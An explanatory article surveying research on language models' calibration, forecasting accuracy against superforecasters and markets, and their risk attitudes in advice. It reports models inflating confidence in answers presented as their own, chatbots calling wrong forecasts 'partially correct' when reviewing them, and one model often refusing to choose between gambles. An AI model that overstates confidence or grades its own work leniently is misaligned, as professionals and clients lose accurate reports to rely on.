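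Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports how often the model declined to answer factual questions when it had no sources to consult. It declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was lower, but by less than the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 did better if only right answers are counted, but a pharmacist checking a dose might well prefer Mythos 5 because it gave fewer wrong answers.

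### Why is stated confidence too high?

One proposed cause is the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and testing reward a model for giving an answer, even a wrong one, over saying that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that learns from such tests should always guess. This fits the earlier finding that models kept answering when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. It explains less well why they state high confidence in the guess, because a model could guess every time and still state 25%.

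Training on human ratings may explain the high numbers better. If people prefer responses that sound sure, a model trained on their ratings will sound sure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the automated raters used in this kind of training give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right.

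In their own experiments, they compared six openly available models before and after developers had trained them to follow instructions, using exam questions from 57 subjects. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the ECE of the models' internal word probabilities by 0.131. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 0.027. The confidence that models stated in writing was also generally less well calibrated after the training. The experiments didn't test the parts of that training separately, so they can't show how much of the worsening came from human ratings.

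Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They showed each model a question with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. On average, models gave the same answer a probability 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference was 11 points.

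The models rated all four options of each question in this way. Exactly one option is right, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. When they appeared as the user's answers, the total averaged between 135% and 243%, which is closer to 100% but still incoherent.

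This is consistent with the evidence that models lean towards their users' opinions, because the user in this experiment didn't express one. The message simply contained a question "with answer". The researchers suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

This may also help explain an odd result in Michael and colleagues' study. In one question set, the models rated ready-made answers that the prompt described as their own. About half of these answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54% with the same prompt, so the bias isn't equally strong in every model.

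### Signals inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to some property of the text.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They had the models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often they were right. In the model they examined most closely, an early version of Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a direction in its internal activity that predicted this success rate quite well, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that predicted the confidence the model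 would state. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This suggests that the model's stated confidence does not draw on its internal signs of accuracy.

The model's internal state contained useful information about whether it would get the question right, but its stated confidence barely reflected that information. Miao and Ungar conclude that the problem is poor reporting rather than a lack of knowledge. That is probably too strong, because the internal signal accounted for only about half of the variation in accuracy on new questions.

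They also found that the relation between the directions for confidence and accuracy, measured here in a slightly different way, depended on what the model was asked to do. The two were mildly aligned when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, with a similarity of up to 0.26, but largely opposed when it had to do both in one response, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This may be a reason to ask small models for the answer and the confidence separately. It may not apply to larger ones, because the reasoning models in the LifeEval experiment gave both in one response and were well calibrated.

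In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two even smaller models, with 3 billion parameters each. They collected wrong answers in which the models had expressed high confidence, replaced each one with the correct answer, and changed nothing else. In many cases, the model was less confident in the correct answer. They then traced which parts of the model caused the change. Cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed about three quarters of the signal that pushed confidence up. Largely the same parts were responsible across different sets of questions.

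Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a built-in tendency for models to state high confidence in whatever answer they have committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. The experiment on the models' own answers fits this interpretation well. Nobody has yet shown that the much larger commercial models that professionals use have the same mechanism.

### What reduces overconfidence?

The easiest remedy is to present the model's answer as if it came from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average in the six open models and by 0.09 in GPT-5.2. A doctor can do this by opening a new chat, pasting in the question and the proposed diagnosis, and asking how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. The experiments used questions with definite answers, such as exam and maths problems, so the benefit for a contested legal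 opinion is less certain.

More reasoning may help too. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, though that gain isn't much larger than the variation between runs. High effort brought no further improvement (0.121). This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than the one in LifeEval because the underlying model is the same.

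Developers can also reward calibration during training. One method gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that score. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model was 90% confident and −0.04 if it was 20% confident. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a weakness in this approach. A model learns only from the responses it produces, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training therefore had few chances to reinforce low confidence, even where it would have received a higher reward. The training improved the average, but the stated confidences remained bunched at a few high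 values. On a harder set of maths problems, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution, CalibSFT, trains the model to state the whole range of confidence levels before the rewards begin. The researchers have the model answer each question 50 times, then give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for the right responses and 20% for the wrong ones. Across all 50 responses the targets average 40%, matching the success rate. The model trains on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that low values are no longer rare.

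The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, another open model. All the training used maths problems, so the last column shows how well the improvement carried over to other subjects.

| Training | ECE on maths | ECE on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.14 | 0.31 |
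| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers barely improved calibration on maths and made it worse elsewhere. The full method cut calibration error by well over half in both columns without reducing accuracy. But it still left an average gap of 18 points on general questions, which is large and suggests that a developer who wants good calibration on medical or legal questions may have to train on such questions.

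Miao and Ungar also tried to correct the models' stated confidence directly. For each question, they read the model's internal signal of accuracy, then adjusted its internal state until its stated confidence matched that signal. On maths problems, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 in one model, from 0.351 to 0.033 in another and from 0.360 to 0.107 in the third. The method requires a separate pass through the model, and the reported confidence was an average over 50 attempts.

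Zhao and colleagues adjusted the ten parts that contributed most to overconfidence in two language models. On questions about obscure facts, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the other, a version of Llama. The largest reductions on exam questions were smaller, about a third for one model and a little over half for the other.

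A gentler adjustment gave Llama a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161), even though it left the ECE at 0.063 rather than 0.018. Part of the improvement in ECE probably came from pushing all the numbers down towards the model's low average accuracy. Ann, the imaginary forecaster who gave every patient the base rate, had a perfect ECE for the same reason. Both techniques also require access to a model's internals, so people using a commercial chatbot can't apply them.

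A professional firm can record how often a model's answers prove right at each level of stated confidence. If answers the model rates at 90% prove right only 70% of the time, the firm can read "90%" as 70%. Statisticians have standard methods for this kind of correction, and Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform them. Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction learned from routine tenancy disputes will probably still overstate the model's accuracy on an unusual one. The firm would need a separate record for each kind of work, with enough entries to be meaningful, and would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model.

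## How well do models forecast world events and court cases?

When a model answers an exam question correctly, the answer may have been in its training data. This can't happen with a question about next month's election, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI, which publishes results from many AI tests, gives this as a reason for testing models on real forecasts. Forecasting questions are also closer to what professionals want to know, such as whether a claim will succeed.

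Researchers who can't wait for future events often test models on past events that happened after training ended. In these backtests, it is harder to ensure that the model hasn't already seen the outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) treated questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as unseen by four Claude models, but its own list of training dates shows that three of the four were trained on later data, up to January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Web search adds another risk because a model may find an article from after the event.

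### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the best-known live test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) contains a disputed claim based on it. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which the institute generates from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other sites where people bet on or forecast events.

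The superforecasters answered one round, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them, ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score (lower is better) for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price implied a 70% chance and the event happened:

Market's error = (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

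Error of a forecaster who said 80% = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Adjusted score = 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecaster median were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute had projected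 parity for late 2026, so the result came a few months early.

Running one of these systems is different from asking a chatbot for a probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI superforecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, which is slower and more expensive than a normal chat. Cassi's software, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number.

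### Is it really parity?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). It argues that the institute compared improving models with two-year-old results from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally make and update their forecasts in teams, and there is good experimental evidence that teams forecast better than individuals.

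Metaculus's regular tournaments largely address the point about the date. In each one, ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer some of the same questions as the bots while the tournament is running. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, then combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

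| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros' lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's July article cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus contests as evidence that humans forecast better. That fairly described the 2025 results, but the gap has nearly closed since.

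Another objection is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the humans by luck. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores of 527 entries from the institute's published data. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was demanding because it used the market price on the due date, while entrants had seen only a price from ten days earlier.

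Without that correction, two entries beat the market, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. Dominus argues that it's fair to leave them uncorrected because other people had singled them out in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the obvious human benchmark from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for leading a large field on much the same questions, and luck may have contributed to that lead.

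An entrant could also do fairly well by repeating the market price, which everyone sees, including the superforecasters. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what pure copying would score on ForecastBench's published index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026.

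| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price can't by itself explain the last two scores. It could explain most of an ordinary model's score, since seeing the price added about 16 points and the models would have done even better by repeating it. But no market quotes a price on whether a particular client will win in court, so for such questions the first row is probably the better guide to how a plain model without search would perform.

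Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One market question it cites, whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can largely be answered by looking up climate data. Dominus found that half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

The institute cautions that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Early results have reversed before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions in March 2026, but that three had slipped back by April. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had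 published no results from it by early December.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests together provide good evidence that the best systems now forecast public events about as well as leading human forecasters. The evidence that they forecast better is much weaker.

### What a single model can do

Metaculus also runs simple bots, which give one model a standard prompt and a summary of recent news. In spring 2026 only one of them, which used GPT-5.1, finished in the top 20 of 173 bots. Similar bots had always reached the top ten before, and one won in early 2025. The extra engineering in other bots seems to matter more than it used to.

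Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year. This is an informed guess by a commentator who talked to researchers at the institute, and nobody has measured the lag directly.

Li and colleagues asked six models 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, without giving them search, news or market prices. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only modestly better than that baseline.

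Newer versions were no better. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, even though some of the answers may have been in its training data. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, did worse than the base rate. The researchers did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices. Such a comparison needs care because a market's final price includes news that a model without search had no access to. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) addresses this problem by using the price on the date when the model's training data ended.

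Models can do much better on a narrower professional question. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for always forecasting the base rate. However, this was a backtest, and some of the trials may have been in the models' training data.

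A DeepSeek model scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. When the researchers repeated the questions six times, about a fifth of its forecasts switched between 0% and 100%, while the typical forecast from the other models moved by only about two percentage points. Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to check whether its forecasts are stable.

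### Four chatbots at the World Cup

A good probability is only useful if it leads to good advice. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested whether it does on all 104 matches of the tournament. A day before each match, four chatbots searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money at real odds. After the match, they received the score and assessed their own forecasts.

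The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three possible results, so a forecast that gives each a one-third chance would score 0.667. The last column shows how often a chatbot called its forecast "incorrect" when its top pick had been wrong.

| | Top pick right | Brier score | Return on bets | Admitted being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 0.471 | −18% | 49% |
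| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68% | 0.473 | +8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.483 | +4% | 86% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68% | 0.471 | +10% | 61% |
| Betting market | 68% | 0.469 | | |

All four chatbots chose the same result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the betting odds. None had a better Brier score than the market, though the gap between the market and the best chatbots is too small to mean much over 104 matches. The chatbots' top picks won more often than they had predicted, so they were underconfident, unlike most models on hard factual questions. Some of this underconfidence arose because favourites did unusually well in this tournament.

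Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, but 58% of its bets were against the market's favourite. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and earned about 10%, as much as betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned.

The ranking could easily have changed if the results had been different. Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market lost money for all four chatbots, but their figures show that Grok made a profit on its five such bets, which are too few to prove anything either way. The more reliable finding is that nearly identical probabilities led to very different decisions. This fits the earlier experiment in which models kept answering questions even when their stated confidence made it unwise. An adviser who has checked a model's probabilities still has to check its recommendation.

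The chatbots' assessments of their own picks should also be read with care. ChatGPT called 55% of its wrong picks "partially correct". That can be fair, since a forecaster who picked a win but gave a draw a 30% chance was not simply wrong when the match was drawn. But the chatbots made mostly the same mistakes and judged them very differently. If a firm asks a model to review advice the model gave earlier, the verdict may depend more on which model it is than on how good the advice was.

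### Forecasting a lawsuit

A fair test is harder to arrange for court cases, because the facts usually come from the judgment, which the court writes after reaching its decision. A tribunal that has found for an employee may well describe the dismissal in a way that makes the result look inevitable. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment tribunals, notes that most research in this field relies on such judgments.

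The same problem probably affects *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), whose author works for a legal AI company. Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 1,000 decided cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the court had found a violation. The expected calibration error was about 0.16, which is large given that the text may have contained hints. Passing the models' estimates through two standard formulas for combining evidence raised the error to about 0.46, so extra processing of a model's estimates doesn't necessarily help.

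For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. At each filing, they made a new forecast of whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They used only what was on file while a case was still open, which excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the forecaster on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

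In that forecaster, a language model read each filing, answered a fixed list of questions about it and wrote a short summary. The probabilities came from gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method that combines hundreds of simple sorting rules. The trees used 98 pieces of information about each filing, including the area of law, the type of parties, the rulings so far, and the record of the judge and law firms. The most useful was how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. In effect, the system looked up a base rate, which a chatbot answering from memory can't do reliably.

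The outcome the system rated most likely was correct for 61% of the documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test, would have been correct for 45%. Forecasts that gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning were right 97% of the time, and equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. But only about one document in 20 received such a confident forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, accuracy fell to about half.

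Forecasts based only on basic facts about the case and its progress were 58% accurate. Adding the text of the filings, comparable cases and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three percentage points, almost all of it in cases that were fairly clear to begin with. Forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers allowed for its eventual length. Injury and other tort claims were the easiest to predict, while business, property and intellectual property disputes were the hardest, so a commercial firm would get the least help with much of its work.

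Some of the "losses" that the system predicted so confidently may have ended with a payment to the plaintiff. Many parties settle privately, and the court record then shows only a dismissal, which the study counts as a loss for the plaintiff. Recorded settlements made up 34% of the study's cases, whereas an earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two-thirds of cases settled. A lawyer who abandoned a claim because the system gave it a 95% chance of "loss" could be giving up a settlement.

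Lera and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2010 study by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, which found that lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. They also cite evidence that parties who reject a settlement offer often do worse at trial. The system's confident forecasts seem more trustworthy than lawyers' confidence in their own cases, but nobody asked lawyers to forecast the same cases. Lawyers also know things that the court file doesn't contain, such as how a witness is likely to come across or what the other side has offered in private. A sensible use of such a system would be to challenge a lawyer who is sure of winning a case to which it gives even odds.

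Clients with a choice to make often need a conditional forecast, such as what will happen if they refuse an offer. The litigation study didn't test those. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there still considered the systems worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

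Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose clients who refuse settlement offers usually end up with more money. They may have refused because their cases were strong, and if so, refusing would not help a client with a weak case.

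## How do models weigh risk, and does their financial advice fit the client?

Even with a good forecast, a client still has to decide what to do. Suppose a client can settle a claim for £40,000 or go to trial, with a 50% chance of winning £100,000 and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Ignoring legal costs, the expected value of the trial is the average result if the client could repeat it many times:

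(0.5 × £100,000) + (0.5 × £0) = £50,000

A risk-neutral client looks only at expected value and goes to trial, but a risk-averse client may take the settlement, giving up £10,000 of expected value to avoid the gamble. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a client finds as attractive as the gamble. The lower it is, the more risk-averse the client.

Economists often describe risk aversion with a formula in which each extra pound is worth less than the one before:

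Value of £x = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A client with an r of 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher r means more risk aversion. If r is 0.5, the formula becomes 2 × √x. The settlement is then worth 2 × 200 = 400 and the trial is worth 0.5 × 2 × 316 = 316, so the client settles. The certainty equivalent of the trial is £25,000, because 2 × √25,000 is also 316.

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which economists call probability weighting. This differs from misjudging a probability, because a client may know that the chance of a ruinous costs order is 1% and still worry about it as much as a 5% chance would justify.

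### Working backwards from choices

Researchers estimate r from a series of choices because they can't observe it directly. If a model chooses a sure £30,000 over the trial but chooses the trial over a sure £20,000, its certainty equivalent is between those amounts, and its r is between about 0.42 and 0.57. With more choices, researchers can estimate several parameters at once, including one for how consistently the model picks the option it seems to favour. A computer searches for the values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the actual choices.

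Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model turns its internal scores into a choice of token using the same formula economists use to describe people's slightly random choices. They could therefore read the strength of a preference from the scores of openly available models, but had to estimate it from repeated answers for commercial ones.

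In one study, twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and how much that return varies. In one example, the choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer in a single token, without reasoning. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a client could get a different portfolio depending on which company had built the model. Moving an option to a different place in the list could also change how much a model favoured it.

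### Reasoning models and conversational models

Models that can reason before answering behave differently from those that can't. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. They changed the order of the options, presented the outcomes as gains or losses, and sometimes asked the models for an explanation. They also described some gambles in words ("70% chance of $100") and showed others only as a list of 20 or 100 past payouts.

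The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost like a risk-neutral calculator. Their choices correlated with the calculator's at 0.86 to 1 across all the versions. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. The conversational models' choices often changed with the order of the options or a switch from gains to losses, and changed a great deal when the models saw past payouts instead of stated odds. An adviser who pastes in a fund's past returns could therefore get different advice from one who summarises them.

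Neither group of models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had almost no correlation with the calculator's (0.14), partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The test also used only three basic pairs of gambles. Surprisingly, the switch between gains and losses affected people less than it affected the conversational models.

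Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is the main reason some models' choices are closer to expected value than others'. Asking models to explain their choices helped less reliably. A one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, but a mathematical one often moved them back.

The fitted parameters need more caution than the choices themselves, because they depend on which version of the formula is used. In one version, people's risk parameter was 0.87, where 1 is risk-neutral, and most models had similar values. Most of the difference between people and models in that version came from how randomly people chose, especially between losses. In another version that fitted the data about equally well, the same people had a value of 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion.

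### The newest models

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November. The basic choice was between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that takes 10 but refuses 9 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

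The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models rose steadily towards that figure. GPT-4.1's was 7.57, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. The models also became less sensitive to wording. The researchers suspect that both changes occurred because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious and gave more varied answers than the other three leading models in that test, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

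In another version, the researchers asked models to decide for a person by estimating what that person would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents for five of the nine models.

| Model | Deciding for itself | Deciding for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

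GPT-5.6 Sol treated the human as risk-neutral, which most people aren't. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allowed more realistically for human caution. But the models had no description of a particular person, so the test can't show whether any of them would have estimated a real client's attitude to risk correctly.

The size of the stakes also affected how the models treated risk. With gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral. With gambles worth $10 million, it accepted a sure sum about 8% below the gamble's expected value, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one about 24% below. A firm that tests a model on small sums may therefore find it more cautious with a client's life savings. The experiments used only even odds, so they show little about how these models treat a small chance of disaster, which is often what a professional most needs to know.

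### A narrow band of human attitudes

A model may recommend a cautious option because it overestimates the danger, or because it judges the danger correctly but still favours caution. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by asking for both a danger rating and a decision. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, assigned emergency patients to levels of urgency, and invested in a simulated market. The researchers then compared how cautiously each model and person acted at the same level of perceived danger.

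Five of the six models kept roughly the same order of caution from task to task, so a model that was relatively cautious with patients was also relatively cautious with money. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, but the models all clustered near the human average.

Six models will usually span a narrower range than 100 people, even if both come from the same distribution, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Still, a client at either end of the human range is unlikely to find a model whose default risk attitude matches theirs. A user can change the default by describing the client. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026), three older models had risk scores of around 10 when they answered an investor questionnaire as a "risk-averse"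 person, and 34 to 39 as a "risk-seeking" one. Buchanan and Foster found that further training could also give a model a chosen risk attitude with high precision. Both methods require knowing the client's attitude first.

### Can a model predict what a person would choose?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used records of lottery choices by about 1,300 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave two older OpenAI models each person's age, sex, education, income and city, and asked them to choose as that person would. The table shows the average r for the people and for the models imitating them.

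| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o overstated people's caution in every city. One of the Sydney lotteries paid either 20 or 0.5, with equal chances. Someone with the real participants' average r would value it at about 7.3, while someone with GPT-4o's figure would value it at 1.7. The reasoning model, o1-mini, came closer in three cities but was about as far off as GPT-4o in Dhaka. The paper concludes that both models generally overstate caution, but o1-mini understated it in Hong Kong.

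For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers also translated the instructions into Chinese. This made the imitations less accurate in all four comparisons, even though most of the original participants had answered in Chinese. By far the largest change was for GPT-4o in Nanjing, where the estimated r rose from 0.36 to 0.95, against a true value of 0.13. The researchers suggest that the models had learned too little about Chinese language and culture. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

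Age, sex, education and income also can't reveal much about a person's attitude to risk. A human expert with only those facts would probably predict individual choices badly too, but an expert could ask the client.

### Mistaken beliefs and different preferences

Giving a disease the wrong probability is an error of belief, because there is a correct answer, whereas choosing a sure £40,000 over an even chance of £100,000 is a matter of preference. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested language models' beliefs and preferences separately, using ten classic psychology questions about beliefs and six about preferences. They asked each question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, typically human or neither.

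The twelve models dated from 2023 and 2024. The larger and more advanced ones gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions and GPT-4 on eight. On the six preference questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly human-like on five and GPT-4 on three.

Some of those human-like answers were inconsistent rather than simply cautious. In one question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second question, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

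Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made the larger models' preferences more like people's. If so, later training in mathematical reasoning seems to have had the opposite effect, since the newer models in the two studies of gambles mostly chose by expected value. Those models are more consistent, but not necessarily better at advising people.

In the opening example, someone with the average r of the Sydney participants would value the trial at about £30,000, so they should accept the £40,000 settlement. A risk-neutral model would do the arithmetic correctly but recommend the trial, which would be the wrong advice for that client. Attitudes to small lotteries are a rough guide to a £100,000 claim, but people tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise, which strengthens the case for settling.

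### What makes an investment suitable?

Regulators require financial advice to be suitable, meaning that it fits the client. Suitability depends on the client's willingness to take risk and capacity to bear a loss. Willingness is a preference, and advisers usually ask about it in a questionnaire. Capacity depends on facts such as age, income, savings, how long the client can leave the money invested, and how soon some of it must be available as cash.

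Suppose two clients both tick "willing to take above-average risks". Stocks then fall by 40% within a year, while the rest of each client's portfolio keeps its value.

| | Dora, 32 | Eric, 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Next planned withdrawal | In 30 years | £50,000 in a year, to pay off a mortgage |
| Savings after the fall, with 80% in stocks | £40,800 | £40,800 |
| Savings after the fall, with 40% in stocks | £50,400 | £50,400 |

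With 80% in stocks, Dora has lost £19,200 on paper and has three decades to recover. Eric has lost the same amount and can't pay off his mortgage. To be safe against a fall of this size, he can hold only about 40% in stocks, however bold he feels. An adviser who gave both clients the same portfolio would be mistaking Eric's willingness to take risks for the capacity to absorb losses.

### When one answer decides the portfolio

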